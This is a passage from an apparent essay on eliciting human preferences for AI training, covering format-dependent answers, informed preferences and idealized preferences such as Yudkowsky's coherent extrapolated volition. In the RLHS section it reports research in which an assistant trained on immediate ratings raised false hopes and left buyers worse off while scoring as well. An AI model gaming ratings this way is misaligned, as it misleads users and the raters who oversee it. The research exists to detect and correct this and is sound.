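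A developer could still fit one reward function to such data, but its ranking of the two bets would depend on how much of each kind of data she collected. Suppose she collects 100 choices and 100 pairs of prices, with results in the same proportions as in that experiment. She treats each choice and each pair of prices as a comparison, assumes that everyone has the same reward function, and uses one β throughout. The safe bet wins 74 of the choices and 34 of the price comparisons, or 108 out of 200, so the fitted reward slightly favours it. With 300 pairs of prices instead of 100, it would win 176 out of 400, and the fitted reward would favour the long shot.

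Estimating a separate β for each method doesn't solve the problem. With 100 answers of each kind, the best fit sets β for pricing to zero, which treats the prices as pure noise. The choices then determine the ranking, only because 74% is further from an even split than 34% is. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* describes a similar problem in psychology. When the estimated effect of one method vanishes, the supposedly general trait becomes specific to that method. The data have then determined the reference method, which the researcher should have chosen in advance on theoretical grounds.

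Such conflicts also occur in feedback on language models. In 2023, Hritik Bansal, John Dang and Aditya Grover reported in *Peering Through Preferences* that ratings and rankings implied different preferences about 60% of the time, for both human and AI annotators. Ties presumably account for part of this, since random choices between two verdicts would disagree only half the time. They also trained models on each kind of data. Judges preferred the models trained on rankings when the evaluation also used rankings, but not when it used ratings. Testing the models therefore could not settle which data better represented people's preferences, because the test itself had to use either ratings or rankings.

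### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised in 2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change people's answers to fit a preference model. Researchers usually change the model when the answers don't fit.

The subjects compared short paths of a delivery vehicle across a grid. Each move subtracted one point, each coin added one, and reaching the destination added 50. Under one preference model, partial return, people favour the path with the higher total score. Under another, regret, they favour the path that departs less from the best possible play. The two models conflict when one path takes a detour to collect a few coins and the other heads straight for the destination but ends before reaching it.

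Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried several ways of moving people towards each model. The table shows whether people's answers fitted the intended model significantly better than a control group's did.

| Intervention | Subjects per group | Towards total score | Towards good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score or the regret of each path | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
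| Training in one game, then testing in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making. In a further experiment, some squares moved the vehicle to a random place, and the question was which path people would "prefer to start with." This wording was meant to make them consider where the vehicle was likely to end up. It didn't do so to a significant degree, but it brought their answers significantly closer to the regret model. With nine or ten people in each group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The unintended shift suggests that designers can't easily predict what a change of wording will do.

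Getting people to follow a model more closely also didn't guarantee a better result. People trained to compare total scores did so, but the rewards learned from their answers led to good play less often than those learned from the control group's answers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change only how a person expresses her reward function, not the function itself. This is plausible in their experiments, because they taught subjects the scoring rules and could check the learned rewards against them. The rules provide the constant that the method-effect model lacks. Nobody has such rules for judging a chatbot's reply about a divorce. The methods are also of limited direct use for language models for now, since most language-model training concerns single responses, where these preference models largely agree.

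The experiments cast doubt on whether different methods always measure the same preference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is a bad decision even if it wins. Someone may favour the winner when asked about outcomes and a person who didn't buy a ticket when asked about decisions. Her answers are consistent because the questions are different, and averaging them would produce a preference that corresponds to neither. If she is asked only "Which path do you prefer?", she has to decide which of the two questions to answer.

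Some distortions affect every method at once. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier findings that people who believe their answers will train a system sometimes override their own judgment to teach it the norms they want it to have. If annotators do this both when rating and when comparing, the two methods will agree, and the agreement will look like convergent validity. Training annotators can also produce misleading agreement. If a developer trained them until their ratings always matched their comparisons, the match would result from the training and would no longer be evidence that both methods measured a preference the annotators already had.

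## Informed preferences

Suppose an annotator is judging two answers about a medicine and doesn't know that one recommends a dangerous dose. She may well prefer that answer whether she rates the two separately or compares them. Her ratings and comparisons then agree, and combining them cannot reveal the mistake, because she made both without knowing that the dose is dangerous.

Gabriel asks what an AI agent should do when its user lacks important information about her situation. The agent could aim at her informed preference, which is what she would prefer if she knew the relevant facts she now lacks and were otherwise unchanged. This is narrower than full-information theories of a person's good, which usually assume that she also reasons better.

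### Changing a belief or changing a concern

The standard model of decisions under uncertainty separates what a person believes from what she cares about:

value of an option = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × how much she wants it)

An annotator's informed preference is the one she would have if she kept the same wants but held the probabilities the facts support. Suppose she gives a clear, safe answer a value of 10, a clumsy but safe one 6, and a harmful one −100. She compares a clear answer with a clumsy one and thinks both are safe, so she prefers the clear one by 10 to 6. Then she learns that the clear answer has a 20% chance of harming the patient. Its value falls to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so she prefers the clumsy answer. If someone had instead persuaded her that clarity doesn't matter, her preference might also have switched, but that would be a change in what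 she wants.

Some experiences are hard to place on either side of this line. A woman can accurately describe how a slaughterhouse kills pigs and how often the stunning fails. She then watches footage of it and stops buying pork, although the film contained no fact she couldn't have recited. Perhaps she learned what a failed stunning looks like, which she couldn't have learned from the failure rate. Or she may have known all of it but never thought about it while shopping, or the film may have made her care more about pigs.

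Asking her beforehand to predict what the film would show could help separate these explanations. If she predicted it accurately, she learned few facts from it, though she could still have been surprised by how it felt to watch. People disagree about whether that feeling is knowledge of the slaughterhouse or only a reaction to it. It would also help to know whether the effect lasts. If she is buying pork again a month later and her beliefs haven't changed, the film probably affected her attention. Even then, it is unclear whether her informed preference is the one she had the day after the film or the one she had a month later.

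On the narrow definition, the footage counts only as far as it changes her beliefs. Applying this definition strictly therefore requires measuring beliefs as well as preferences, which few studies do.

### Light bulbs before and after the facts

The most direct way to measure an informed preference is to supply the information and ask again. Allcott and Taubinsky (2015), in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, did this with 1,533 Americans from a nationally representative panel. Participants had $10 to spend and chose between one compact fluorescent bulb and four traditional incandescent bulbs at 15 different relative prices. They then read two screens of information and made the 15 choices again. A small group skipped the first round to test whether a wish to be consistent kept people from changing their choices, and it didn't seem to. One of each participant's choices determined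 what they actually received.

The treatment group learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescent bulbs and $16 with a fluorescent one, including electricity, and had to type in the difference. A control group read about bulb sales and the number of bulbs in American buildings. Before seeing the cost information, people were willing to pay $2.90 more for the fluorescent bulb than for the incandescents, and the information raised that premium by an average of $2.30. When the two packages cost the same, about 77% of the treatment group chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group.

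A $2.30 increase is small beside a $40 saving. Many people disliked fluorescent bulbs for other reasons, and those who still chose incandescents may have been well informed. Others may not have absorbed the information. With some prompting, 89% of the treatment group typed the right answer while looking at the screen, but only about 30% gave a matching saving in a survey afterwards. The effect on willingness to pay was about a third larger among that 30%. Telling people a fact evidently doesn't guarantee that they will believe it or remember it when they choose.

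To interpret the $2.30 as the effect of ignorance, Allcott and Taubinsky have to assume that their screens were a "pure nudge", which informs everyone, draws full attention to energy costs and does nothing else. They call this assumption perhaps the greatest weakness of their approach. The assumption also covers more than the narrow definition, because it treats inattention to a known fact as the same kind of mistake as not knowing it. By that standard, the slaughterhouse film could count as information even if the woman learned nothing from it.

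Their second experiment gave similar information to shoppers in a large home improvement store. The information had no significant effect on what they bought, and Allcott and Taubinsky estimated that any effect was at most around five percentage points. Shoppers in the control group could find more information for themselves than the panel members could, and the store had many more distractions. Either would explain why the results differed, but only the second implies that the same facts influence choices less in a shop.

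### Pharmacists and headache pills

Researchers don't have to choose what to tell people if some people already know the relevant facts. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) compared experts with ordinary shoppers in markets where the national and store brands are physically the same. For headache remedies, the average consumer chose the national brand 26% of the time, compared with 9% for pharmacists.

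If ordinary shoppers would buy as pharmacists do once they knew what pharmacists know, then about 17 percentage points of the average consumer's choices reflect missing information. An advantage of this measure is that pharmacists spend their own money and nobody has arranged the facts for them. But pharmacists also differ from other shoppers in income and in how much they trust manufacturers, so knowledge may not explain the whole gap. It is also not obvious that a nervous buyer who finds the familiar packet reassuring is making a mistake.

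Using experts as a proxy works best when taste matters little, as in a choice between two pills that contain the same drug. A developer could likewise have doctors judge medical answers. The doctors would catch a dangerous dose, but they might also prefer technical language that a patient can't follow. Their ranking would then be better informed than the patient's, but it would not be the ranking she would give if she knew what they know.

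### Estimating how a group would answer

Political scientists have tried to correct for ignorance statistically. They estimate how answers to a survey question vary with knowledge among people with similar characteristics, then predict everyone's answer as if all of them were well informed. The adjustment for other characteristics matters, as an invented example shows. Half the respondents are renters and half are homeowners:

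| | Share who are well informed | Support among the poorly informed | Support among the well informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Homeowners | 60% | 50% | 30% |

The unadjusted survey shows 41% support for the policy. Counting only well-informed respondents gives 37.5%, because three-quarters of them are homeowners. Giving both groups the answers of their well-informed members yields 45%. Similar simulations with American election surveys from 1988 and 1992 suggest that ignorance makes the public look more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others.

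The 45% estimate assumes that poorly informed renters would answer like well-informed renters if they knew more. Goldin and Reck had to make a similar assumption to estimate the preferences of employees swayed by a default. People who follow politics may differ from their neighbours in ways that no survey records, so an apparent effect of knowledge may come from the traits that lead people to seek it out.

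Randomized experiments avoid that problem because chance decides who receives the information. Gilens (2001) used both traditional surveys and experiments in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, and found that specific facts, such as whether crime is rising or how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, significantly influence Americans' political judgments. Measures of general political knowledge did not adequately capture this influence. A simulation that raises everyone's general knowledge may therefore leave out the fact that would have changed their answer. Such a simulation also estimates the opinion of a group, so using it to infer one user's ranking of two options requires assuming that she resembles the average member of her group.

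### Bets on other people's answers

These methods all rely on someone else to supply the knowledge or to stand in for the person who has it. A fourth approach pays people to find out for themselves. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) starts from the random-offer method of Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, which gives people a reason to state their price honestly but often too little reason to learn what the product is worth to them.

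A version of their example shows how badly honest answers can mislead. Each person is equally likely to find a new product worth £1 or nothing. Everyone sees the same free demonstration, which is equally likely to be honest or flattering, but nobody knows which. An honest demonstration pleases only the people who would value the product, and a flattering one pleases everybody. Someone who was pleased should therefore estimate that the product is worth 67p to her. If the demonstration was flattering, everyone says 67p. If it was honest, half of them say 67p and the other half say 0p, for an average of about 33p. The true average is 50p in both cases, so a company would have done better to guess 50p without asking anyone. A larger sample doesn't help, because everyone's errors depend on the same demonstration.

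Camara and colleagues add a bet in which each participant, before stating her own price, predicts the average price that the others will state and earns a large bonus for accuracy. This gives her a reason to try the product properly. If she liked the demonstration but finds the product worthless, she can infer that the demonstration was flattering and that people who relied on it will state high prices. Participants keep learning until it no longer improves their predictions, and by then their remaining errors have little in common and average out.

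Camara and colleagues prove that, with a large enough sample and large enough bonuses, this mechanism has an equilibrium (a situation in which nobody gains by changing only their own strategy) that yields the true average value. There may be other equilibria in which nobody learns because nobody else does. Even then, the estimate is at least as good as that of a planner who knows people's initial expectations but asks them nothing.

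Camara and colleagues' second theorem proves that no mechanism, however much it pays, can guarantee even the lower standard in every equilibrium for statistics like the share of people who would buy at a given price. Suppose half the people in one population would value a product at £10 and half at nothing, while everyone in a second population would value it at £5. People who haven't tried it say £5 in both populations. The average is right each time, but at a price of £8, half of the first population would eventually buy the product and none of the second would. If one person's value is no guide to anyone else's, betting on other people's answers gives people no reason to find out their own values.

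Preference datasets depend on a statistic of that kind. The share of annotators who prefer response A to response B is the share who place a positive value on getting A instead of B. The average of those values doesn't determine the share unless everyone's preferences are equally strong. Camara and colleagues propose a simple betting scheme for committees, in which members vote between two policies and predict the vote margin, but they justify it for the special case of equally strong preferences. Their theorems also allow the planner to spend without limit, and they leave testing the mechanisms on people to future work.

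### Ratings after the purchase

People often learn the most informative facts about an option after they have chosen it. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* quotes a definition by the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, in which perfect information includes what people would know "if they had a chance to live out the consequences of each choice". In RLHF, annotators usually judge a response before anyone has acted on it.

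In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that immediate ratings give a model an incentive to raise false hopes, because they depend on what the person expects to happen, and the response she is rating can change what she expects. They propose simulating the consequences before collecting feedback. The simulated outcomes come from a model that doesn't see the conversation, so the assistant can't improve its score by exaggerating. Their mathematics holds the person's wants fixed and changes only whose beliefs about the world determine the expected value. The narrow definition separates wants from beliefs in the same way.

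They trained two versions of a shopping assistant, one on immediate feedback and one on hindsight feedback. A larger language model, playing the customer, supplied both kinds of feedback. Then 200 people each tried one version. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked the assistant about three products whose features only the assistant could see. They decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

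| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |

True utility is −1 for a product that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for the cheapest product that meets it. Immediate ratings were nearly the same for the two assistants, although one left people worse off on average than buying nothing would have. The fall in ratings from 3.74 to 2.65 is good evidence that information affected them, because the same people rated the same conversation on the same scale and the main change was in what buyers knew.

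Hindsight was unusually easy to provide in this task because Liang and colleagues assigned each participant a requirement, so a single fact settled whether a purchase had succeeded. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice about a divorce has no such fact to check. Participants who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so they had no new reason to mark down an assistant that had talked them out of a suitable product. Buyers learned about only one product, whereas Mansbridge's standard would require knowing how every choice would have turned out. Liang and colleagues also simulated revealing all the outcome information, so a developer has to decide how much of it to show an evaluator.

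Outcomes can also mislead. A sound investment may lose money, and a client who has just seen the loss may give good advice a low rating. Averaging ratings over many simulated outcomes would reduce this problem if the simulation gives each outcome the right probability. Otherwise, the hindsight rating will be informed, but it will give some outcomes too much weight and others too little.

### Which facts, and in what order

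Nobody can take in every fact about two options, so someone has to choose which facts to supply. To supply only those that would change a person's preference, a developer would already have to know how she would respond to them. Stopping early is also risky. One true fact may favour an option and the next may count more heavily against it, so hearing only the first can leave her further from her informed preference than hearing neither.

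Allcott and Taubinsky tested one such choice by having some of the treatment group read only about the fluorescent bulb's lower costs, while others also read that it contains mercury and takes time to warm up. The effects on willingness to pay did not differ significantly. This suggests that mentioning those two drawbacks matters little, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of a dollar.

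The order of the facts shouldn't matter to someone who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. Each fact multiplies her odds by a number that reflects how strongly it supports one conclusion, given what she has already learned, and her final odds are the same in any order. People may not update this way. Imagine a man who rates a proposal from 0 to 10 and supports it above 5. He starts at 5, and each fact he hears moves him halfway towards the score that the fact suggests. Suppose one fact suggests 9 and another suggests 1. If he hears the favourable one first, he moves up to 7 and then down to 4, so he opposes the proposal. If he hears it second, he moves down to 3 and then up to 6, so he supports it.

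If the order in which people learn facts affects their preferences, "what he would prefer if he knew the facts" has no single answer. Showing him both facts side by side and letting him reread them might remove the effect, though he would still read one first. In a group discussion, the speakers would determine the order. Allcott and Taubinsky showed their two screens in random order, so their average covers both orders. This is sensible for estimating demand for light bulbs, but it doesn't show which order reveals what a particular person would want.

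Informing people also requires choosing how to present the facts. Allcott and Taubinsky presented the running costs as a total over eight years, $56 against $16, with a bar graph and an audio recording. They could have said that a fluorescent bulb saves about $5 a year. The two statements give nearly the same information, but $5 a year may be easier to dismiss, and neither version is neutral.

### Disagreement that remains after the facts

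Information could reduce format effects that come from ignorance. An employee who knows nothing about pensions may treat the default as advice, but she has less reason to do so once she understands the plan. But preference reversals between bets were common in the 1990 experiment even though participants had the same facts about the bets in both tasks.

Participants may not have worked out what each bet pays on average, but knowing this gives them little reason to favour either bet when the averages are about the same. They may also not have realized that their answers conflicted. However, discovering the conflict doesn't always lead people to resolve it, since some of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants kept to their reversals even at a cost.

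A direct test would vary both the information and the response format, to see whether ratings and comparisons agree more often among informed people. The studies of light bulbs and shopping assistants can't show this, because each used the same format before and after the information. The betting mechanism doesn't avoid the problem either, because its second stage asks for a price. A participant who has learned everything about a long shot may still price it above another bet, even though she would choose the other bet. Camara and colleagues point out that other ways of eliciting willingness to pay would also work, but those put the answer in money too.

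Informed preference is therefore most useful as a target when a missing fact settles the ranking, as with the dangerous dose or the television without 8K resolution. When a patient understands two treatments and has to weigh a longer life against worse side effects, she may have no facts left to learn. Her ranking can still depend on whether the doctor asks her to choose between the treatments or to rate each one.

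## Idealized preferences

A patient who knows every relevant fact about two treatments may still choose in a way she would later reject. She may be too frightened to weigh the options, or unable to imagine living with the side effects for ten years. She might want the riskier operation mainly to impress her brother, and wish she didn't care what he thinks. Her idealized preference is what an improved version of her would prefer, or would want for her. The improved version is informed and more rational, imaginative or reflective than she is. Gabriel lists ideal preferences as a possible goal for AI systems, separate from instructions, intentions and revealed preferences.

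### Four ways to improve a person

The philosopher Richard Brandt wanted a way to criticize desires without assuming any values in advance, so that people could not call a desire irrational simply because they disapproved of it. In 1979 he proposed a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, describes it as a process in which a person repeatedly and vividly pictures all the information that would affect particular desires of hers. She may draw on logic, the accepted science of her day and factual claims that public evidence supports. It is rational for her to desire whatever she would still desire afterwards. If a man's dread of dogs fades once he has often pictured how gentle his neighbour's spaniel is, his wish to avoid it was irrational. If he still wants to avoid the spaniel, Brandt has no further ground for criticizing that desire.

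Limiting the therapy to the science of the day makes it easier to carry out, but Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, objects that this limit makes a person's good depend implausibly on when she lives. A smoker in 1900 could have completed the therapy without learning that smoking causes lung cancer.

Peter Railton's 1986 version addresses a different problem. A perfectly informed person doesn't need a map, so if the standard were what she wants for herself, a lost tourist would have no reason to buy one. Railton therefore asks what a person's improved self would want her actual self to want or pursue. The tourist's improved self considers the tourist's real situation with full and vivid information, makes no errors in reasoning or in matching means to ends, and would want the tourist to buy the map. Rosati (1995) calls the improved self in theories of this kind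 the Ideal Advisor.

David Lewis distinguishes wanting something from valuing it in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989). An addict may crave a drug and wish that she didn't. For Lewis, to value something is to desire to desire it, and something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which he takes to be the fullest imaginative acquaintance with it that people can have. If the addict vividly imagines life with the drug and still wishes to be rid of the craving, she doesn't value the drug, however much she wants it.

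In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes a goal for a superintelligent machine. It should work out what humanity would wish if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. Yudkowsky didn't want the machine's programmers to write their own moral opinions into it, because later generations might find some of those opinions as appalling as people now find slavery.

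Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in Yudkowsky's terms Fred's decision is A but his volition is B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting other people. His real motive is hatred, although he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Correcting a belief is enough in the first case, but the second also requires changing what Fred feels.

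"Coherent" refers to agreement between people. For Yudkowsky, a strong and settled wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. In a later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he says that the machine should act to the extent that most existing people, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things.

In all four versions, the standard still comes from people's own attitudes. Loeb sees the appeal of this, because if a person's good had no connection to what motivates her, it would be unclear why she should care about it.

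### The convergence premise

Idealized preferences would be a procedure-free target if every sound way of improving a person and asking for their preferences led to the same ranking. One developer could begin with facts and ask the improved person for ratings, while another could begin with vivid experience and ask for comparisons. These choices would then affect how hard the ranking is to find, but not the ranking itself. In the same way, two people who add up a column of figures, one from the top and one from the bottom, get the same total unless one of them makes a mistake.

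This argument assumes convergence, meaning that for any two options the system has to rank, every sound method of improving the person would lead them to rank the same option higher. "Sound" must be defined without reference to the resulting ranking. If a developer rejects methods because they lead to an unwelcome ranking, the remaining methods will agree only because the developer chose the ranking first. Coherent extrapolated volition also requires some convergence between people, whereas an assistant with one user requires only that the methods agree for that user.

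Convergence is plausible when a preference rests on a simple mistake. Fred will choose the diamond after any process of reflection that includes opening the boxes. Convergence is less plausible when reflection changes what a person cares about. In a simple model of this, let x be how strongly a woman favours her career over time at home, from −1 (entirely for home) to 1 (entirely for career). The same considerations might persuade her wherever she starts, so that each round of reflection moves x halfway to 0.6. Or she might spend more time on whichever she already favours and learn to appreciate it, so that each round changes x to 1.5x − 0.5x³.

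| Starting value of x | After eight rounds, with the same considerations each time | After eight rounds, with growing appreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | −1.00 |

If appreciation grows, a slight initial difference produces opposite rankings. Both rankings are stable under further reflection, and each version of the woman could approve of the route she took. Her satisfaction with her final ranking is therefore not evidence that other routes would lead to the same one.

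Yudkowsky writes that different starting definitions of volition might converge on the same final definition or might fall into different "self-consistent attractors", much as the woman's two starting points do. He also thinks it unlikely that there is a single grand theory of what matters for everyone to discover. If there isn't, people will have to settle some questions by choice.

Rationality alone doesn't guarantee convergence either. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A more rational version of her would presumably break the circle, but she could do so in three ways:

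| Preference she reverses | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |
| C over A | A, B, C |

A participant who chooses the safe bet but prices the long shot higher has ranked the two bets in opposite orders. Each ranking is consistent on its own, so consistency requires her to revise one of her answers but allows it to be either one. She may be more likely to keep whichever she thinks about first.

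### Judging lives from the inside

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, considers choices between whole lives and argues that a person's fully informed preferences cannot serve as the standard of her well-being. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the writer Gwern, describes the options for an ideal judge who compares lives. If she doesn't live them, she may miss something that only experience can teach. If she does, she either remembers the earlier ones or forgets them.

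If a judge tries lives one after another and remembers them, the earlier lives affect how she experiences the later ones. After years in Tokyo and Paris, she can learn what a remote fishing village is like for someone who has lived in those cities, but not for someone who has never left the village. The order also matters, because the village might feel restful after Tokyo and dull after Paris. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she can live each one as its owner would, but she may praise village life while living in the village and city life while living in the city. She then has to combine verdicts that she reached without knowing the others, and different ways of combining them can favour different lives.

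Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's further claim that the limitations these theories remove help shape people's capacity to value things. Some of what a villager loves about her village may depend on her knowing no other.

Rosati reaches a similar conclusion from differences of character. In a review of her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Norlin (1995) illustrates Rosati's argument with a choice between two lives, one spent caring how other people feel and the other stubbornly ignoring it. Unlike choosing a flavour of ice cream, this choice determines which sensibilities a person will develop. To appreciate both lives fully, an advisor would have to change character so completely between them that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

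Norlin replies that Rosati shows that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only if the advisor must know everything about the options. A theory that required only what the person is capable of knowing might escape them. *Against utilitarianism* reports that some later defenders also lower the standard. Stephen Campbell proposes comparing lives in pairs and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, as people do in ordinary life. Anton Tupa denies that the judge must adopt each life's viewpoint, because he doubts that knowing what an experience is like reveals much about its value.

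Campbell's reply works well when one life is clearly better, but a rough ranking can't settle a close comparison if the judge's answer depends on which life she lived last. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives up the single viewpoint and argues that how good a life is for a person depends on how she feels about it while she is leading it. The city-dweller then doesn't have to judge the village, but her preference between the two lives no longer determines which is better for her. A learning system that needs a ranking would have to compare her satisfaction in the two lives on some common scale.

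These objections matter more for advice about having children, emigrating or joining a religious order than for most requests to a chatbot, because following such advice can change the person who would judge it. They barely affect someone comparing two soup recipes, who will have much the same character whichever she picks.

Rosati also questions the advisor's authority. As Norlin explains, an advisor needs empathy to understand how much a blunt person hurts her friends by listing their faults. If the blunt person has no empathy, she may not care what her empathetic advisor wants for her. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are also part of her motivation. This helps if she wants to be kinder, because the advisor then represents something she already cares about. If she doesn't, the advisor's wants are no more her own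 than a stranger's would be. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes avoiding that result as the basic intuition behind desire-based theories, which judge a life by ends that are not alien to the person living it.

### One fact in many forms

Brandt's therapy requires a person to represent facts vividly, but she can represent the same fact in many ways. Velleman objects that these representations may affect her desires differently, in which case the facts alone don't determine what she would want after the therapy.

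Suppose a patient considering an operation can read either that 90% of patients survive it or that 10% die. An ideally rational person would recognize these as the same fact, so in this case idealization might remove the effect of wording. She could also watch a film of the operation, read the diary of someone who recovered, or talk to a man whose wife died from it. These aren't equivalent, and logic doesn't determine how strongly she should respond to each. Requiring the most vivid presentation doesn't help much, because the film shows the surgery vividly but leaves out the healthy decades that may follow.

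A defender could require her to consider every form, but someone would still have to decide how often and for how long she sees each one. If she watches the film ten times and reads the diary once, she may form a different preference from a patient who did the reverse. The form in which a fact is presented is therefore an ancillary condition, like the default option in a pension plan. Brandt, Railton and Lewis all require vividness or imagination, so all three face this problem.

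### When a change counts as an improvement

Many experiences change what people want without adding a false belief or a logical error. Suppose that ten years of trading bonds reliably make people care more about money, and ten years of hospice nursing reliably make them care less. Each job could be teaching people something about what money is worth, or distorting their judgment. People who have done the job tend to see it as a lesson, but they would probably see it that way even if it had distorted their judgment. Excluding both experiences would leave the idealized person knowing less, and including both would require deciding which comes last, which could affect what that person wants.

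When a process measures something independent of itself, people can check whether a change improves it. *Against utilitarianism* quotes a 2005 argument by David Enoch about a watch. People replace its battery because they want the watch to match the actual time. If the time were whatever the watch displayed, every reading would be right and they would have no such reason to replace it. Enoch argues that most defenders of idealized preferences similarly can't justify idealization by saying that it makes the response more accurate, because they believe that the ideal response determines what is valuable.

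One answer is that people already defer to calmer and better-informed versions of themselves. Someone who writes an angry email may wait until morning to decide whether to send it, and she can do this without believing that her morning self will detect a fact about value. Because she trusts her morning judgment about emails, a developer has some reason to trust it too. The developer has much less reason to trust a version of her that has reflected for a thousand years, because no one has ever deferred to such a version.

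Lewis gives second-order desires priority, so an addict's wish to stop craving outranks the craving. That seems right for addiction, but a man who grew up in a strict household may want to dance and wish that he didn't. If that wish came from fear of his father, many people would side with his desire to dance. Knowing which desire is second-order doesn't show which one an improved version of him would keep.

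### If the routes diverge

A developer who doubts that idealizations fully converge could keep only the rankings they all share. This applies the unanimity rule to improved selves instead of procedures. If each improved self's ranking is transitive, the shared ranking is too, so it contains no cycles. It can leave some pairs of options unranked, and a commenter on *Against utilitarianism* defends these gaps. If some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the commenter would call the two lives incomparable, just as a definition of baldness needn't classify every head. Similarly, Yudkowsky wants the machine to keep options open and wait where humanity's future choices are unpredictable.

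The shared ranking still depends on which idealizations the developer admits. If the developer admitted even one strange idealization, such as a course of reflection that ends in indifference to pain, the shared ranking would no longer place a painless treatment above an equally effective painful one. Excluding that idealization is sensible, but the developer needs a reason for doing so besides the result.

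Ranking options by the proportion of idealized selves who favour them would reduce the influence of any one strange route. If 80% favour the painless treatment, the system would rank it higher. But the result depends on how the idealized selves are counted because, as with procedures, splitting one route into several slight variations gives it more votes. Proportions can also produce a cycle when there are more than two options. If a third of the idealized selves rank the options A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

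A developer could also let the actual person choose how she is idealized. Yudkowsky would do something like this by asking whether Fred wants a given desire to count before working out what his other desires imply. Letting the person choose is the best answer to Rosati's worry about authority, because she is less likely to regard an advisor as a stranger if she chose the advisor herself. But she may be undecided, or her choice may depend on whether the question mentions wisdom or loyalty to her present values. She might also choose an advisor who never learns anything upsetting. Asking what she would choose if she were wiser requires another idealization, which starts a regress.

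### The rational agent inside

Economists have had a parallel dispute. When people choose inconsistently, behavioural economists often try to recover the preferences they would have without errors of reasoning, attention or self-control. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that this amounts to assuming that each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, which the person's psychology distorts. They objected that psychology provides no evidence of such an agent, and no reason to expect that removing errors would leave a context-independent ranking.

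A woman might order soup when she can smell it from the counter and salad when she can't. She knows what both dishes contain, reasons correctly and has no trouble controlling herself. Smelling the soup makes her want it. A version of her with perfect reasoning might make the same choices, so there may be no error to remove and no single preference to recover.

Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct preferences for mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. The example of Fred's box supports his reply, since one can say that Fred chose A by mistake without claiming that Fred has a complete ranking of everything. This makes it reasonable to correct particular mistakes, but it doesn't justify the convergence premise. If correcting the mistakes leaves the woman with two context-dependent preferences, a system that needs a single ranking still has to choose between them.

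### Checking a prediction about an ideal person

Nobody can observe a person in the ideal state, and Yudkowsky remarks that people have no display showing their volition, so a machine needs a procedure for working it out. Not every procedure called an extrapolation is one. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that imagines Fred replaced with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

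Predictions about small improvements are easier to check. A developer could have a model predict how a person will answer after a night's sleep or a week of thought, and then ask her again at that point. If the model gives each of 100 people an 80% chance of changing their minds within a week, about 80 should do so. Yudkowsky's measure of distance, how hard it would be to explain a volition to the present person, helps show where such checks are no longer possible.

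| Distance | Yudkowsky's description | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Short | She would readily agree if someone explained it | Explain it and ask her |
| Medium | It would become obvious only after long education and argument | Educate a few volunteers over months or years |
| Long | Her present self finds it incomprehensible | None |

Even the short-distance check can mislead, because a skilled explainer might persuade her to agree to something she wouldn't have concluded alone. To test for this, a developer could have a second system argue that her idealized preference is the opposite. If she readily agrees with whichever explanation she hears first, her agreement measures persuasion. Volunteers who undergo long education raise the order problem again, because each can take only one route and nobody can observe what the same person would have concluded after a different one.

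Accurate predictions over short periods also give limited support to predictions over long ones. Two models might both correctly predict how people's views change in a week but disagree about the effects of a century of reflection, and no experiment can settle that disagreement. Agreement between several models would be weak evidence if they had learned from similar data, since they could share the same errors.

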